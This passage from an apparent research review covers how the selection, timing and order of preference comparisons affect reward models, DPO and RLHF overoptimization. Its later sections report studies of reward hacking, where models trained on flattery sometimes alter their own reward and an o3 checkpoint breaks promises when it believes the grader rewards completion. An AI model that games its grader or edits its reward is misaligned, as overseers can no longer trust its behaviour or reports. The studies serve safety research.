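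$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\lVert z \rVert_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|z^\top \theta^*|},$$

where the numerator measures the remaining uncertainty about the gap and $H(\lambda)$ is the information that the allocation provides. The true weights are unknown, so the program has to estimate them as the answers arrive.

Zhao and Jun prove that one of their algorithms, to leading order, needs close to the fewest possible labels, and their methods also did better than earlier ones on real preference data. But uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the gap between two replies roughly quadruples the labels needed to tell which is better. A developer who mainly wants a good policy may not care which of two almost equal replies is better.

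In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues observe that the reward gap measured by an outside reward model and the policy's own implicit reward gap often give contradictory ratings of the same data. They propose a measure that combines the two. The most promising pair would have a large gap under the outside model, so its label is reliable, and a small implicit gap, so the policy still has something to learn.

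### Close pairs under a different loss

Pang and colleagues also found that close pairs do harm under DPO. When they trained on 5,000 easy, intermediate or hard pairs from the same dataset, performance declined as the pairs got harder. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both replies less probable instead of making the better one more probable.

MixDPO applies DPO to the easy pairs and then ordinary supervised training to the hard ones, so that on hard pairs the model imitates the winning reply and ignores the losing one. In a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, about 7,400 counted as hard. After the same first stage, the researchers tried continuing with DPO on the hard pairs, stopping, or imitating the winning replies. Imitation gave the best length-corrected win rate. MixDPO reached 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO.

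The result depends heavily on the rating difference used to define a hard pair. Raising that threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-corrected win rate to 6.5%. On Arena-Hard, the method scored 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%.

MixDPO doesn't show that comparing two close replies is informative, because supervised training uses only one reply from each pair. Imitating the preferred replies from 7,400 easy pairs at the end might have helped just as much. The method also doesn't help a developer who is training a separate reward model, which learns only from the difference between two replies.

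### The same curricula on different data

Curriculum-RLAIF changed both the order and the data, so Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Their mixed data add deliberately good and bad replies to the unguided ones used in conventional training. They ran three other curricula, which sorted pairs by reward gap, with each kind of data and the same number of pairs. The table averages the policies' win rates over three models and three tasks.

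| Order of the pairs | Unguided pairs only | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No easy-first order | 87% | 87% |
| Largest gap first, under the model in training | 90% | 93% |
| Largest gap first, under an outside model | 88% | 91% |
| Largest gap first, under DPO's implicit reward | 89% | 91% |
| Lin and colleagues' four stages | – | 93% |

The mixed data improved the other curricula in 26 of 27 cases and made no difference in the remaining case. With the same data, all four curricula performed similarly, so having pairs of varied difficulty matters more than how they are sorted.

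Sorting helped more on mixed pairs than on unguided ones, so the effects of order and data aren't simply additive. But the top figure for mixed pairs comes from shuffling whole stages. Shuffling individual pairs might have given a higher figure, in which case more of the gain would be due to the data.

Two other results show that the gains depend on which pairs are used, not only on putting easy ones first. A curriculum that shifted gradually from the easiest pairs to the hardest but left out the intermediate ones won 87% of the time with the two smaller models, compared with 92% for the full method. Training only on the easiest pairs, with no curriculum, gave an average win rate of 85% across all three models, lower than conventional training.

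The easy pairs behind that last figure were of a different kind from those in Wibisono and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Replies written under instructions to be good or bad may differ mostly in tone, and learning to recognise rudeness does little to help a reward model choose between two polite answers.

### Active selection compared with random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy writes new replies throughout training and a judge labels them. Its experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The judges were three open reward models (one deliberately weak) and three versions of GPT-5. Random and active selection used the same number of labels and updates.

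The active rule first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's replies, estimated from $M$ samples as

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(y^{(m)} \mid x).$$

The rule Oh and colleagues tested keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the pairs of replies with the largest implicit reward gaps. This second step is odd for a rule meant to select for uncertainty. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI labels, describes a rule that picks the smallest gaps instead, though both papers trace their rule to the same work by Muldrew and colleagues. Oh and colleagues' negative result therefore may not apply to the version in *CoAct*.

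Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. In two of these, the policy trained on actively chosen pairs beat its starting model only 49% of the time. Actively choosing the pairs also made each cycle of collecting data and updating the policy about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with nine for random selection.

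The one clear benefit of active selection was that it sometimes kept the policy's general abilities from collapsing. The table shows results for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, averaged over three seeds. Changes in accuracy on seven standard tests are in percentage points.

| Judge | Random: win rate | Random: change in accuracy | Active: win rate | Active: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver (specialised in safety) | 54.9% | −9.6 | 75.9% | +0.1 |
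| DeBERTa (weak) | 78.9% | −12.4 | 97.4% | −0.4 |
| Skywork (strong) | 73.6% | +0.3 | 72.7% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | +0.3 | 65.1% | +0.8 |

The large losses come from occasional severe failures rather than a steady decline. With the first two judges, the standard deviation between seeds was 14 to 16 points under random selection and less than one under active selection.

Active selection didn't prevent every collapse in accuracy. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. In one of those three, where a Llama model learned instruction-following from the weak judge, random selection raised accuracy by 1.1 points. With only three seeds per combination, the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

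### Why uncertainty-guided exploration can still work

These results seem to clash with the large savings that Asghari and colleagues reported for uncertainty-guided exploration, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Separate, updated after every batch | None, because DPO trains the policy directly |
| What the rule selects | A pair of replies for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs of replies |
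| Measure of uncertainty | Disagreement among 100 small networks | Entropy of the policy's replies |
| Size of policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Main baseline | Pairs from the starting model | Random pairs from the current policy |

Part of the conflict comes from the different baselines. The tenfold saving is measured against offline training, so it includes the benefit of using the current policy's replies. Both of Oh and colleagues' methods already had that benefit, so their result conflicts only with the smaller gain that Asghari and colleagues got from replacing random pairs with uncertain ones.

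A separate reward model probably accounts for much of the rest, because the most informative comparison for the reward model may not be a good one for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues could ask about an uncertain pair, update the reward model, and then also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies. In DPO, the same pair has to serve both purposes, and an informative pair can be a poor training example if close pairs destabilise DPO, as Pang and colleagues argue. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model, their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of the online scheme.

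Entropy is also a poor substitute for disagreement about rewards. A request for a poem has high entropy because a model can answer it in many ways, even if the reward model accurately predicts which poems people like. The formula as written also sums over all the words in a reply, so it favours prompts with long replies. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier study that fitted a reward model as the preferences came in, found that both the estimate of uncertainty and the rule for using it were critical. Its best method drew two plausible reward functions at random and asked for a comparison between the replies that each rated highest.

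Even with a good estimate of uncertainty, seeking the most uncertain pair may not be the best rule. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated candidate replies with 30 language models and estimated rewards with an ensemble similar to that of Asghari and colleagues. They compared random choice, several rules that seek uncertainty or good replies, and two new rules that look for a large difference in quality. One of the new rules takes an optimistic estimate of one reply's reward, $\overline{r}$, and a pessimistic estimate of the other's, $\underline{r}$, then picks the pair that maximises

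$$\sigma\big(\overline{r}(y) - \underline{r}(y')\big).$$

The new rules did best overall for training both reward models and policies, and they matched or beat other methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. This fits Wibisono and colleagues' finding that easy pairs are more useful. It also shows that active selection can outperform random choice when the candidates are diverse. Replies from 30 models vary far more in quality than several replies from one policy, so there are more varied pairs to select from.

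Model size is a less convincing explanation. Oh and colleagues suspect that active selection helps stronger models less, but Asghari and colleagues' policy was larger than any of the models Oh and colleagues used.

A decisive experiment would use the same base model, judge, prompts, number of labels and number of generated candidate replies in every run. It would train policies with a separate reward model and with DPO, and test each method with pairs chosen at random, by ensemble disagreement and by Oh and colleagues' rule. In the DPO runs, the ensemble would choose pairs but not train the policy. If disagreement helped only with a separate reward model, the two published results would be compatible.

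The same experiment could separate timing from selection if the researchers also trained fresh reward models on the actively chosen comparisons in shuffled order.

### Data suited to the model that chose them

Actively chosen comparisons are a biased sample of the comparisons a developer cares about. Suppose 90% of prompts are routine and 10% are sensitive, but the selection rule draws half of its comparisons from each group. A reward model that is wrong on 5% of routine comparisons and 30% of sensitive ones has an error rate of 17.5% on the chosen data and 7.5% on the full range of prompts. The developer can correct the estimate by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its chance of selection. This correction fails if the rule always takes the highest-ranked pair, because most pairs then have no chance of being selected and weighting can't make up for their absence.

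The bias can also affect training. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, extra questions about sensitive prompts would only make its scores for those prompts more precise. Real reward models are approximations, so they fit the most frequent questions in the data at the expense of others, which is sometimes what the developer wants. Reweighting the data to its natural proportions would remove the bias but also much of the extra emphasis on uncertain cases.

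Reusing the data raises another problem, because a comparison that helped one model a lot may help its successor little. Gao and colleagues found a mild version of this when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on comparisons ranked by a three-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's ranking helped, but slightly less than the larger model's own. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, two models' rankings of prompt difficulty had a correlation of 0.68, and more than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in each model's hardest quarter were also in the other's. Difficulty therefore carries over fairly well between models, but uncertainty may carry over less well because it depends on which comparisons a model has already seen.

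## Whether order changes how far the reward is exploited

A reward model can predict human choices well and still give high scores to a few kinds of bad behaviour, which reinforcement learning then makes more common. Changing the order of comparisons might therefore affect overoptimization, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls, even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same. The clearest evidence is about what happens when developers stop collecting comparisons.

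### When the questions stop

When Christiano and colleagues asked every question at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and policies trained on it did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated the same sequence of events forever. Untrained policies lose many points and win few, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about losing points but very little about scoring.

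Starting policy training with an undertrained reward model can also do damage. Before training the policy on Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model for 200 epochs on comparisons of random play. They wanted to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested on nine games whether a reward model can still be exploited after it has learned from a whole run, including the skilled play at the end. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded games and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. A simulated annotator answered according to the game's true score. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent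 from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning as they trained. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

A shortage of comparisons can't explain this, because the frozen reward model had all its labels from the first step, whereas the original agents spent most of their training with reward models that had fewer. But none of those labels compared the new agent's own behaviour. During ordinary training, new comparisons correct a loophole soon after the agent starts to exploit it. A frozen reward model can contain corrections only for loopholes that the first agent found. Ibarz and colleagues had also added these three games because they are hard to explore, so a second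 agent may easily have reached situations that the first never did.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward exploitation only with frozen reward models. Exploitation also occurred while preference queries continued, especially with noisy labels, but it was temporary.

Further questions help only if the annotator recognises the problem. To encourage exploration, human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour.

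These experiments support collecting preferences on the current policy's behavior, but they don't test the effect of the order in which a reward model learns from a fixed dataset. Christiano and colleagues changed which comparisons the reward model received, and Ibarz and colleagues changed the agent while keeping a finished reward model fixed.

### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect preferences in rounds. Wolf and colleagues measured how exploitation of the reward changes from one round to the next, using small models so that they could repeat each experiment many times. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with seven billion parameters supplied the preferences and measured true quality.

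Each of the four rounds added 1,000 comparisons, one per instruction, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, the researchers used both reward models to score its replies to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

After the first round, the policy's gold score dropped steeply once its KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, this collapse disappeared in all three setups that restarted the policy from the original supervised model each time.

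| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Number in round four | Gold score in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | Much better than in round one at high divergence |
| Sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than with the newest round only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200 |

Pooling did best, and the researchers attribute this to the larger dataset, since more data also reduces overoptimization in a single round. The sample from all rounds supports that explanation, because it also mixed old and new comparisons but had no extra data and gained little.

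The first row of the table is better evidence about timing. The round-four reward model trained on the same number of comparisons as the round-one model, and the policy started from the same place, yet the policy exploited the round-four model much less. The main difference was which policy had written the replies. This was the only setup with just four seeds, but the result fits the Atari experiments.

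Further rounds of preference queries did not eliminate exploitation. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup. Average scores did not show the whole problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models, the difference first shrank as the policy became more like the one that wrote the training data. It then grew again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first. A policy trained for long enough still produces replies outside the range that the comparisons cover.

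The researchers also tried to carry information between rounds through the reward models themselves, by averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score any of them gave. With the smallest reward models, averaging scores or weights worked about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling the data.

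### Damage that stays in the policy

In the setups above, the policy restarted from the supervised model each round. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, which saves computation but lets early mistakes carry over. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted improved every round with the same method of sampling comparisons.

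The researchers blame falling entropy. After long training, the policy produces much the same replies every time, so there are few alternatives that reinforcement learning can reward. The preference data may also suffer, because the same policy writes the next round's replies, and the reward model learns little from a comparison between two similar replies.

A compromise worked better. For each new round, the developer moves the previous starting weights only part of the way towards the weights that the policy had reached:

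$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ the policy continues, and with $\eta = 0$ it goes back to the supervised model. Policies that started from a mixture improved from round to round on average and benefited from a larger reward model, but the runs with the worst overoptimization did not recover.

This is good evidence that early exploitation can have lasting effects on the policy. Wolf and colleagues trained every reward model from scratch, so they did not test whether early comparisons leave a lasting weakness in a reward model that keeps training from round to round. Asghari and colleagues kept one reward model throughout but did not compare it with a freshly trained one.

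Restarting both models is the safer choice on this evidence, but each new policy then has to relearn everything, which limits how far it can improve in a round.

### From mild to serious gaming

A developer also chooses the order of whole training stages, and an exploit learned in one stage may affect the next. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, starting with tasks that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models a task they had not been trained on, in which they could alter their own reward. Some models did so, though rarely. Training them not to game the early tasks made this less common but did not eliminate it.

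Training on overt reward hacking also increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts in later experiments, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable there. Exploiting the reward then conflicts less with their instructions, but the model can still generalize in undesirable ways.

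These findings show that mild gaming can lead to serious gaming, but they don't show that the order of the tasks is responsible. Testing this would require training on the same tasks in reverse order or mixed together. A simple model of reinforcement learning suggests when the order should matter.

The model comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread during training. It applies to GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. If a fraction $p$ of replies show some behaviour, and their average advantage over the group is $\bar A$, the behaviour's log-weight grows with each batch by

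$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\, p\, \bar A,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose that replies with the behaviour score $g$ standard deviations above the others. Advantages within a group average zero, so $\bar A = g(1-p)$, and the log-odds of the behaviour change in proportion to $g\,p(1-p)$. A behaviour found in 1% of replies therefore grows about a sixteenth as fast as an equally rewarded one found in 20%.

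It might seem to follow that an early stage that rewards an exploit does more harm than a late one, because it makes the exploit common and so speeds up any later growth. But a common exploit also declines faster when a later stage penalises it. If $L$ is the log-odds and each update is small, the two effects cancel exactly:

$$\int_{L_{\text{start}}}^{L_{\text{end}}} \frac{dL}{p(1-p)} = c \sum_t g_t.$$

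Here $g_t$ is the behaviour's advantage at step $t$ and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side is a sum, so the final rate is the same whichever stage comes first.

The cancellation fails if a behaviour is too rare to appear in training and another stage can make it more common. Suppose a model alters its own reward in one reply in a million. A stage that rewards this and samples 100,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no examples, in which case the model learns nothing about it. If an earlier stage on flattery had raised the rate to one in a thousand, the same stage would contain about a hundred examples to reinforce. In the opposite order, the stage that rewards altering the reward would usually have no effect, and the flattery stage would then raise the rate only to one in a thousand.

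A curriculum can therefore teach exploits the same way it teaches skills, by making the next step common enough to learn. The numbers are invented, but the argument implies that an experiment should measure how often serious gaming already occurs at the start of the stage that rewards it.

### Late checkpoints and varied training

A policy can also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model or another automated scoring process. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike.

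To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The experiment used an early and a late saved version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

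| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on choices such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied in strength. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leadership, the results changed comparatively little. The run apparently made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more responsive to the documents in general.

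The experiment did not vary the order of tasks. The late version had just had more training, so it is unknown whether the same tasks in a different order would have produced less reward-seeking. The effect also may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

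If reward-seeking develops, reordering the comparisons is unlikely to remove it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement earns full reward, so training does not penalise the strategy. Adding examples where a simpler shortcut would fail may not help either, because a model that follows the grader's judgement will still get them right. The developer would need to find and correct the grader's mistakes.

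The variety of the training may matter more than its order. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. This is plausible because, if a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them is reinforced by a hundredth of the updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all of them.

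In the toy model, the less likely a model is to reason about its reward at the start, the more varied the training must be before that kind of reasoning dominates. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. This framework could help researchers test such arguments on real models.

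Reordering the tasks doesn't change their variety, but it could still affect how far the model exploits the reward. If the model trains on one kind of task at a time, at first only that task reinforces both the trick specific to it and the general habit of seeking reward, so neither has an advantage. If the developer mixes the tasks from the start, several kinds of task reinforce the general habit, which gives it an immediate advantage. Mixing would therefore encourage reward-seeking slightly more than training in blocks, a drawback of a practice that otherwise protects against early bias. This is only a hypothesis, though, and later tasks would favour the general habit in either case.

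### Goals learned in the opposite order

The best direct evidence that the order of stages can change what a policy pursues comes from a much simpler setting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. An agent might first learn to reach a red cross and then a black diamond, with each stage lasting three million steps. They trained 108 agents on different goals or pairs of goals, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

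The agents chose fairly consistently between pairs of rewarded objects, even though training never required them to make such choices. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back.

Agents continued to value features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new features of the second goal.

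An agent that learns to reach red crosses and then black crosses already heads for crosses when the second stage begins, so it is likely to learn little about black. If the stages are reversed, it is likely to learn little about red instead. Brown and Young found that swapping two stages whose goals shared a feature could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

The researchers could also predict much of this with a method that represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how those numbers change as each training stage rewards its own goal. The method predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. The effect of order is therefore at least partly systematic, not just the result of small random differences that grow during training.

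The maze results bear on exploitation only indirectly, because the mazes gave a true reward, so there was no reward model to exploit, and image-based agents in mazes are very different from language models. But an agent that pursues crosses when the developer meant red objects has learned the wrong goal without losing any reward, much as a policy might learn to satisfy the grader. If satisfying the grader earns reward in every stage, it resembles the shared feature in the mazes, which grew stronger and inhibited the learning of new features.

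### Reordering comparisons and measuring exploitation

None of these experiments reorders a fixed set of comparisons, trains a reward model on each order and measures how far a policy can exploit each model. Two earlier ones come close. When Lin and colleagues reordered the stages of their curriculum, the policies' win rates changed, but a low win rate could mean that the policy either exploited the reward model or learned little from it. Tang and colleagues showed that shuffling a policy's training data could make the policy worse at a given KL divergence, but that policy trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

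The experiment comparing easy-first, hard-first and shuffled comparisons, which would settle whether order affects a reward model's accuracy, could also measure exploitation. The models of Wolf and colleagues are small enough for many repetitions. The researcher would collect the comparisons over several rounds and add two more orders, the order of collection and its reverse. In the order of collection, each reward model would continue from the previous round's parameters, so early comparisons could persist in them. This would also fill the gap that Wolf and colleagues left. The researcher would then train several policies against each reward model, all starting from the same supervised model, and record the gold score and the reward model's own score as each policy diverged from that starting point. If the early comparisons make the reward model easier to exploit, the gold score should peak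 earlier than with reward models trained on shuffled data.

The position of that peak is more informative than accuracy on a test set. In their work on scaling laws, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 1, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. Raising $\beta$ by only 10% moves the peak to about 32 and lowers the best gold score by 16%. These constants are invented, but they show how a modest effect of order could greatly change how long a developer can safely train a policy.

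A cheaper first test would avoid reinforcement learning. The researcher would draw a large number of replies to each prompt from the supervised model once, score them all with the gold model, and then let each reward model pick its favourite out of $n$. The gold score of the favourites shows how much quality a reward model gains or loses as $n$ grows. Every reward model would choose from exactly the same replies, so the results would contain none of the randomness of policy training. But picking the best of $n$ gives a divergence of at most about

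$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only 5.9 for a thousand replies. Wolf and colleagues saw the worst collapse beyond 200, so a reward model that passed this test might still fail under reinforcement learning.

The researcher could also study the timing of questions by training policies with the same number of comparisons, collected all at the start, spread over training, or mostly near the end. After each run, fresh reward models would train on the shuffled comparisons, and new policies would train against those models. If the new policies exploited their reward models as much as Ibarz and colleagues' new agents did, then well-timed comparisons would prevent exploitation only by the policy that was training when they were collected.
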